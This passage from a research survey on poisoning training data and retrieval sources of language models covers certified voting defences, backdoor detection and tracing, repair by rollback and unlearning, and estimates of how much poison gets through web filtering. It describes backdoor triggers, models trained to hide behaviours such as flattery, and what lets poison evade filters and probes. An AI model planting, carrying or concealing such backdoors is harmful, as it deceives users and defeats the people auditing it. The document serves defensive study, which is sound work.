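Much larger guarantees for untrusted images may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean items to get an answer right, a dataset of $N$ items can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the least data. Defenders would then gain most from models that learn from fewer examples. They may also be able to prove more about the models they already have. The basic proof assumes that one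 poisoned item can change a model's vote to anything, whereas *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses details of the models to calculate what effect changed labels could have.

### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. A certificate for the tenth token therefore doesn't hold if an attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) choose each token in turn by a vote among the models, and certify a passage only against as much poisoning as its least robust token can withstand.

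A vote among models can provide two kinds of guarantee. Stability means that an attacker can't change any token of the output, while validity means only that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, such as a payment to the wrong account. Validity is often easier to prove. Suppose each poisoned item can change at most one model's vote, and 500 models cast 300 votes for the leading answer, 150 for the runner-up and none for the harmful answer. The attacker would need about 75 poisoned items to bring the runner-up level with the leader, but about 150 to do the same for the harmful answer.

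In their largest experiment by number of models, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 groups of 100. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of a model with 1 billion parameters on each group. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the system's choice of tool, just short of the maximum of 250. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

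They also certified models of up to 4 billion parameters, which seem to be among the largest language models with a certificate against poisoned training data as of 2026. The models are still far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the guarantees were modest. They fine-tuned 20 copies on people's preferences between answers, so no certificate could cover more than about ten poisoned items. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best stability method certified an average of 8.0 tokens against one poisoned item, but only 1.3 tokens against nine.

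Voting can help even where the proof no longer applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, the attack on one of the smaller models succeeded 48.9% of the time without voting and 5.7% with it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a test, not a proof, so a different attack might succeed more often.

### Answering from each document separately

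Retrieval systems can use the same idea without training any extra models. They normally give the model all the retrieved documents at once, so a single malicious document can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, instead has the model answer separately from each document or small group of documents, then combines the answers.

Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One method extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It then keeps only the common keywords and prompts the model to write a final answer from them, without showing it the documents again. If nine answers mention Everest and one mentions Fuji, the method keeps only Everest. The other method averages the probabilities that the model gives each possible next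 token. With ten documents, one of them can change any average by at most 0.1, so it can't overturn a lead of more than 0.2.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that its answers to 38% of the questions were provably correct whatever the malicious documents contained. The ordinary system had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG's other correct answers had no such proof, though many might survive a real attack. Xiang and colleagues mainly considered one malicious document among ten. In tests with known attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

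Retrieval certificates can cover larger systems than training certificates can because they don't require retraining the model. Xiang and colleagues used the commercial model GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters each. Newer designs combine the documents differently. *PRA-RAG* (2026) takes several small samples of the retrieved documents and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its experiments use collections of up to 8.8 million texts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for a consensus among the documents before deciding which to give the model.

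Differences in wording can also let poisoned data win a vote over an agent's saved memories. Suppose seven honest answers all mean "I don't know" but use different words, while two poisoned answers are identical. If the system counts only exact matches, the poisoned answer wins by two votes to one. *SMSR* (2026) reports a set of runs in which an attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system compared exact wording. When the system grouped answers by verdict before counting, the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time in the same runs and 37.8% of the time over a larger number of runs.

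All these methods need enough good documents. Xiang and colleagues point out that the useful honest documents must outnumber the malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the documents alone. They consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It is less realistic for obscure questions. If only one forum post explains how to repair an old boiler, a system that ignores anything found in a single document will ignore the correct answer too. Answering from each document separately also makes it hard to combine facts from different documents.

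### Outside the proof

A certificate holds only up to a certain number of poisoned items, and an operator rarely knows how many there are. Withstanding 15 is reassuring if an attacker would have to break into a sensor to poison each item, but it means little if anyone can post a thousand comments.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If most of the models make the same mistake without any manipulation, the vote will make that wrong answer harder to change. The certificate covers only the data that the developer divided into groups. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all started as copies of one existing model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Tampering with the training program could do the same. A certificate for the training data doesn't stop a user from tricking the finished system with a cleverly written request.

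Ghitu and Wicker describe backdoors with triggers as an open challenge. Each certificate applies to a single input, so a large lead on an ordinary question doesn't certify the answer to the same question with a trigger added. The operator has to count the votes again for every input, and a close count can be a useful warning. If 250 of 500 models have learned the backdoor, the trigger will split the vote evenly, and the system could ask a person to check before it transfers any money. But if the attacker has reached 450 of the models, the wrong answer will win by 400 votes and have a certificate of about 200.

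## The case for testing and repairing the trained system

The protections described so far act on the data or on how a system learns from it, so they can miss a backdoor inherited from an existing model or added by tampering with the training program. A defender who tests the finished system can look for harmful behavior, whatever its cause.

The argument for testing and repairing the trained system is that data matters only through what the system learns from it. Much suspicious-looking data does no damage, and some harmless-looking data does a lot. Nobody can read the trillions of words in a large training set, but a defender, or a customer who has never seen the data, can put millions of questions to the model trained on it.

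### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some training examples, which begin with a short phrase, teach it to agree with the user. After training, the model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appears. Without the phrase, it still gets about 88% of questions right, so its score doesn't reveal the backdoor.

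Ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger. Even if it appeared by chance in one of 10,000 questions, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary tests can also miss backdoors in image models. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), a trigger added to 1% of the training pictures worked almost every time without changing accuracy on clean pictures.

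Testers can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible one-token triggers but $10^{15}$ three-token ones, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at a thousand per second.

### Questioning the model

Behavioural tests work best when the planted behaviour appears in ordinary use. A tester can detect a preference for Citroën over Renault by asking about the two companies a few hundred times and comparing the answers with those of an earlier model, but only if the tester thinks to ask about cars.

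In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated tester finds a behaviour it has not been told about. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to reveal it when asked. A second language model questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the second model could only chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write a wide range of text openings, which the tested model continued without the usual chat format.

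Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less on models that had learned from examples of it. The test conditions also favoured the tester, since an attempt could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten and every model had a planted behaviour to find.

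Banerjee and Aarne doubt that questioning alone would uncover even a basic backdoor. The tester would have to hit on the trigger by luck.

### Searching for the trigger

Language models can often reproduce pieces of their training data, including poisoned examples. A scanner from Microsoft extracts these pieces, looks for recurring strings, and checks which strings affect the model as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner was less consistent with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

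Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that improve a string step by step never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to break its safety rules even if it has no backdoor.

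A cruder method worked better. The researchers put each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had made sure that the list of tokens included the trigger. A real defender could test every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase, and some of the triggers, such as a style of slang or any discussion of a particular person, had no fixed wording. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes variable triggers as difficult to detect.

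Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models could become easier to jailbreak in general. A model that is unusually easy to jailbreak is therefore worth checking for poisoning, even if nobody can find a trigger.

### Looking inside

A defender who has the parameters can also record the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the probes scored the dangerous one higher more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. But a probe classifies the model's activity on a particular input, so someone still has to supply an input that sets off the backdoor.

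Probes can also miss a backdoor while it is operating. During the original training of the language model Gaperon-8B, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French when it reads a short Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies the same family of models, warns that backdoors learned this early may use the same components as a model's normal processing. A search for unusual activity would then miss them.

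Access to a model's internals didn't give testers an advantage in the AuditBench experiments either. None of the tools that read or altered internal activity did as well overall as the three best questioning tools, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Once someone has found a bad behaviour, the defender can look for the training items that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than general screening, because the defender knows what to look for, but list it as an open problem.

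Testing every combination of training items is impractical, since even 20 items can form more than a million combinations. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, searched by group instead. They started from one input that the attack had caused a model to misclassify, and grouped the training items by their effect on the model's parameters. If the attack didn't depend on a group, they ruled it out, and they repeated this until only the items responsible were left. In tests on images and malware, more than 98% of the items they identified were poisoned, and they found more than 96% of the poisoned items. The method requires the attack input and all the training data, and identifying who was responsible also requires provenance records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, adapted the idea to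 systems in which many participants jointly train a model.

Many newer methods compare gradients. An item's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the model's loss on that item changes as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training item $i$, $g_b$ the gradient of an example of the bad behaviour, and $\eta$ the size of the step. One step of training on item $i$ changes the loss on the bad example by about

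$$-\eta \, (g_b \cdot g_i)$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the sum is positive, training on the item makes the bad behaviour more likely. Take a model with two parameters and a bad example with the gradient (3, 1). An item with the gradient (2, 1) scores 7, and one with (−1, 2) scores −1, so the first is the suspect. The defender removes the items with the highest scores, retrains the model, and checks whether the behaviour has gone.

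Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, carried out all these steps on an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor. The trigger produced the wrong answer to science questions 80.9% of the time, while accuracy on other questions was about 94%. Their most successful method added up gradient comparisons from several points in training, using only the answer and not the accompanying explanation. After they removed the 10% of items ranked highest and retrained, the attack worked 5.3% of the time. Removing exactly the poisoned items would have reduced the success rate to 5.0%. When they ranked items by a single comparison at the end of training, the attack stayed almost as successful as before.

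The method also depended on having a triggered example of the bad behaviour. When the researchers started from other examples, most rankings were little better than chance. Tracing can therefore explain a known backdoor but is a poor way to discover one. Gradients may not be the best basis for tracing. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean items were very similar, while a method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all the poison.

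### Harm that nobody planted

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradients to look for harmless-seeming items that weaken a model's safety training. They searched Tulu 3, a popular dataset for fine-tuning. To make this affordable, they calculated gradients with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, used just its last four layers, and compressed the results. Processing all 939,343 items took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They compared the items with 43,469 unsafe answers, removed the 20% with the most similar gradients, and trained four larger models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak then succeeded:

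| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The judge, which scored each item's content for safety, did little to help the three smaller models. Gradient-based removal helped every model and mostly preserved its general abilities. The gains were smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points, against a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation.

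The filter removed about 188,000 items, many of which were probably harmless. The removed items included a disproportionate number of failed attempts to run code, but the researchers don't claim that these cause the damage. When the researchers increased the share removed to 40%, the jailbreak succeeded against the smaller Llama model 39% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering.

The researchers also examined a case where the cause was known. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They compared 6,000 insecure pieces of code with 6,000 secure ones. In a Mistral model damaged by this training, an insecure piece had a gradient closer to those of the model's harmful answers than a secure piece did 86.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a damaged Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Before the training,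 the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so a check that used the undamaged models would have largely missed the connection. This is a good argument for examining a system after it has learned.

The signal doesn't always carry over between models. When the damaged Qwen model processed the harmful answers from Mistral, the figure fell to 24.7%, worse than guessing. No attacker designed the data in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method would work against someone trying to evade it.

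### Undoing the damage

The quickest repair is rollback, which means restoring a version saved before the poisoned data entered training. Suppose a company saves its model every week and learns in June that a website has been serving poisoned pages. If it recorded that the first of these pages entered training on 10 March, it can restore the last version saved before that date. Without such a record, it has to guess or, if it knows the backdoor's trigger, test the saved versions. Each test can halve the range, so six tests are enough to find the first version with the backdoor among 64. But an earlier version may have learned from some of the poisoned pages without yet showing the behaviour. The company must also repeat any useful training done after the restored version was saved, which requires knowing what data it used.

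Banerjee and Aarne want developers to test every saved version and keep signed records of its data sources, settings and test results. Storage limits how often a developer can save the model. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes two terabytes. A hundred copies take 200 terabytes, but saving a copy after each of 100,000 updates would take 200,000 terabytes.

Retraining from scratch without the suspect source is more thorough, but the developer has to pay for training again. The developer also needs provenance records to find everything from that source, including copies on other sites. Any poisoned data left behind can plant the backdoor again. If an attacker placed 1,000 poisoned pages and the developer found 700, the new model would still learn from the other 300.

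Further training on clean data is cheaper and doesn't require finding the poisoned data, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialised method that alters a model's internal activity during training, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training items from a model without full retraining. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term should apply only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those items. Many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers, and rephrasing the question or training the model a little further can bring those answers back.

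Unlearning does not yet reliably remove the effects of poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed against several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the paper concluded that they offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the defender had identified the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the bad items.

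Deleting data can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds items that together have almost no effect, then requests the removal of some of them, and the remaining items damage the model. Operators therefore have reason to retest a model after deleting data as well as after adding it.

Retrieval systems are much easier to repair, since the operator can delete the poisoned document. But if an assistant has saved notes based on that document, the operator has to find and delete those too.

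### Testing after the money is spent

Developers can test the trained system only after they have paid for the training. Testing also can't prove that a backdoor is absent. If 10,000 randomly chosen questions produce no bad behaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such questions would. But this estimate doesn't cover an attacker's questions, which aren't chosen at random. Banerjee and Aarne add that thorough audits of the largest models are expensive, and that attackers can design backdoors to evade known tests.

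Testing at intervals during training can reduce waste, because a developer who finds a problem early can stop. Fine-tuning is also much cheaper to repeat than a model's original training. More importantly, tests of the finished system can catch problems that no data check was designed to find. A perfect provenance record for the data that Reddy and colleagues studied would have shown only that it came from Tulu 3, and judging the items by their content barely helped the smaller models. The researchers found the weakness by measuring how often the trained models complied with harmful requests.

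## How much poisoned data it takes, and how much gets through

Developers of large models may not need special protection against poisoning if scale and ordinary curation are enough. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. Most of what the attacker posted would never reach the model, because developers discard most of the web text they collect. Whatever did get through would be a tiny part of the training data, and further training on carefully chosen examples should overwrite it. If all this is right, poisoning gets harder as models grow.

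Researchers have now tested each part of this argument, and dilution has come off worst.

### Dilution

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

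The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each next token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the generated text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

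The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Cutting the poison rate to less than a twentieth made almost no difference, probably because the trigger appears in none of the clean documents, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and what follows it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the lower poison rate.

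Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect. However, a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of separate updates that include some poison.

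These results are narrower than they can sound. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), a feature for business readers, warns that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model. The models learned to write gibberish on cue, which is one of the simplest things a model can learn and very different from misleading anyone. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers tested the pretrained models before any of the training that turns a model into an assistant.

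Dilution can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model. The copy had instructions to answer only in German, and every request for a list included a particular name. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, which the model had written for people with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

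Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the request for numbers always occur together in the original 5,000 examples, so nothing in them indicates which of the two goes with German. The ordinary lists rule out the request alone, which leaves the name. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, so it may matter more in fine-tuning than in training on the whole web. It also required enough poisoned examples. In a related experiment, a mixture with 600 produced the planted behaviour 77.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a mixture of the same size with 100. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

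### Filtering

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment is to pass from a web page into a training dataset. They simulated the attack on saved pages, so as not to post anything on real sites. The table shows how much passed each stage:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
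| The page passes a check that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, so the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 poisoned pages to get 250 into the dataset. The introduction to the same study gives the chance of a page getting in as 0.15%, which would lower the number to about 170,000. If the attacker needed the 6 million documents in the earlier calculation, they would have to try more than 4 billion.

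Even checking 190,000 pages is less work than it sounds, because nearly all of them have no comments and the attacker can skip them. Only about 6,500 attempts would involve posting. But only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and an attacker who used only those would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to post the same number of comments. The simulation didn't include moderators and spam filters, which would remove some of the comments.

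The two studies are also hard to combine because their texts differ so much in length. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would be enough. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, they would supply only about a thirtieth of what the attack used.

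The filters did little to distinguish planted comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed curation 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Most of the losses came from filters that evaluate the whole page, which a commenter has little control over. That may be why repeatedly revising the comments to suit the filters didn't significantly improve their chances of passing. Having a copy of the filter therefore helps an attacker less when writing comments than when writing whole documents.

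Some routes, such as web advertising, let no poisoned data through. Graf and colleagues looked at more than a million advertising slots on saved web pages and found no text from advertisers, because advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that a crawler can't read as part of the page, and none of the text a crawler could read came from an advertiser.

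Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which can also remove poisoned text. When Graf and colleagues tried this, planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, so rewriting might stop the gibberish attack. In documents meant to weaken a model's safety training, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Rewriting would leave most ordinary-looking propaganda in place, since claims that one company was better than another survived 65.3% of the time.

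Faulty code gets through filters more easily than faulty text. Zhang and colleagues collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty text and code, and ran it through the filters behind a published code dataset. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories, although about two-thirds of the Poison Fountain files contained errors. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text passed, depending on the filters. The strict filters removed text mostly because it looked like technical documentation, not because it contained errors, and they removed real documentation too.

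A small check suggests that such simulations are realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the pages that Common Crawl had saved from one crawler tarpit. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb contained 36 of these pages, so about one should have reached the finished dataset, and one did.

### Later training

After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, developers train it further to follow instructions. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes a planted preference for one company over its rival. They trained five sizes of model on web text with a poison rate of 0.1%, then trained them on clean example conversations. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model preferred the favoured company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did:

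| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The larger models kept less of the preference, even though they were trained on more poisoned data. The amount of training data increased with model size, so at a fixed poison rate the largest model's data contained 20 times as much poison as the smallest's. This is good evidence that scale protects models against poisoning.

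Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with a different planted behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, again with a poison rate of 0.1%, so that an agent would run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. They then put the models through three stages of clean training to make them useful agents. The figures are for the finished agents, with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request:

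| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who has many chances and needs only one to work, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor is. The rate per try also rises steeply with size. But results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the 32-try measure. When the attacker had to plant an unusual trigger where the agent would read it, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

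The trigger, which only one of the behaviours needed, is a more likely reason for the two studies' disagreement than model size. Size alone can't explain it, since the studies' ranges overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Clean conversations train a model on ordinary questions, which can weaken a preference that shows up in ordinary answers. They never contain the trigger, so they may not affect a triggered behaviour. Clean data can still have some effect, since Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor.

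Later training also had different effects in the two studies. A pretrained model hasn't yet learned to act as an agent, so it has little opportunity to run the attacker's command. On the 32-try measure, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of agent training, which taught the model the skill the backdoor needed. Graf and colleagues' models could already express their preference before instruction training, so that training could only preserve or weaken it.

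The studies also scaled their data differently. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. In Graf and colleagues' study, every model had about 40 tokens per parameter. Any trend with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiment may therefore partly reflect how much data each model had relative to its size. Finally, the preference test compares the probabilities of two answers, so it can detect small shifts, whereas the agent test requires the model to write a working command.

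The agent experiments used much more poison than the gibberish experiment, since a rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, none of Hu and colleagues' five runs produced a working backdoor, and with 2,500 the best result was one success in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents can plant a simple behaviour in a pretrained model, but may be far too few to plant a complicated one that survives everything a developer does afterwards. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker who relied on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 of them into the data.

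### When the number matters and when the share does

Suppose that $k$ poisoned documents contain some phrase and continue it as the attacker wants, while $m$ honest documents contain the same phrase and continue it differently. A model that simply reproduced its training data would follow the attacker with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

An invented trigger appears in no honest documents, so $m$ is zero and the probability is 1, however large the dataset is. The attacker only needs enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the pattern, which depends on their number rather than their share of the dataset.

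Honest documents usually contradict a false claim about a well-known subject, so the claim's effect depends on the poisoned share of documents on that subject, not of the whole dataset. If 250 poisoned documents make the claim and 750 honest ones contradict it, a model that matches those proportions would give the claim a probability of 25%. If the developer collects ten times as much data, there will be about 7,500 honest documents, and the probability falls to 3.2%. The attacker would then need 2,500 poisoned documents to get back to 25%. A false claim about a subject that hardly anyone writes about, such as a small company or an obscure chemical, may behave much like a trigger because few honest documents contradict it.

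Real models do more than reproduce frequencies, and the evidence that share governs beliefs is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Because each of Graf and colleagues' models learned from about 40 tokens per parameter, it is possible to work out how much poison each one saw. The table pairs models that saw similar amounts at poison rates ten times apart. The shifts are in percentage points, measured after pretraining:

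| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

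In three of the four pairs the shifts are within two points of each other, so before instruction training even this preference seems to have depended more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data. Few web pages may say outright that Citroën is better than Renault or the reverse, which would make $m$ small. Or the larger models may have learned more from each example, which would have hidden the effect of dilution. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models with more data also had more parameters. The effect also levels off at around 20 points, so the last two pairs would look similar in any case.

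Hu and colleagues' smaller runs don't settle the question either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the unusual trigger, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The datasets grew with the models, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens, so the poisoned share fell. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains why the backdoor worked most often in the middle model. Each result comes from a single run, and runs in this study vary so much that the peak may be chance.

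The case for share is strongest when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

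$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

Halving the poison rate would halve the damage if $a$ were 1, and cut it to a quarter if $a$ were 2. The simplest theory predicts 2, but the measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues attribute this to the way learning cuts off the influence of rare, extreme data.

With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the dataset grows. To spoil a model twice as large, trained on twice the data, an attacker would need about twice as much poison if $C$ and $a$ stayed the same. But both rose with model size and changed during training, so nobody can simply extend the curve from small models to the largest ones. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies, and the law may not hold at a rate as low as 0.00016%.

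### Poison Fountain and other real attempts

The best-known public attempt to spoil training data is Poison Fountain, which launched in the winter of 2025–26. Its organizers write on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism reports that the project asks website owners to hide links to its faulty data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will find them. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

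So far the public evidence of its reach is slight. Zhang and colleagues found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, all from the developer's own address. The one independent site they identified didn't appear in those crawls. More documents could be on undisclosed sites or in the collections of AI companies, which don't publish what their crawlers save.

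Fourteen documents are fewer than 250, and even that comparison makes the project look more effective than it is. The 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain generates new text with a variety of errors for every request. This variety makes its output hard to remove as duplicates, but the errors may not push a model in any one direction as a result. Krestnikov's maths experiments, described earlier, suggest that scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones.

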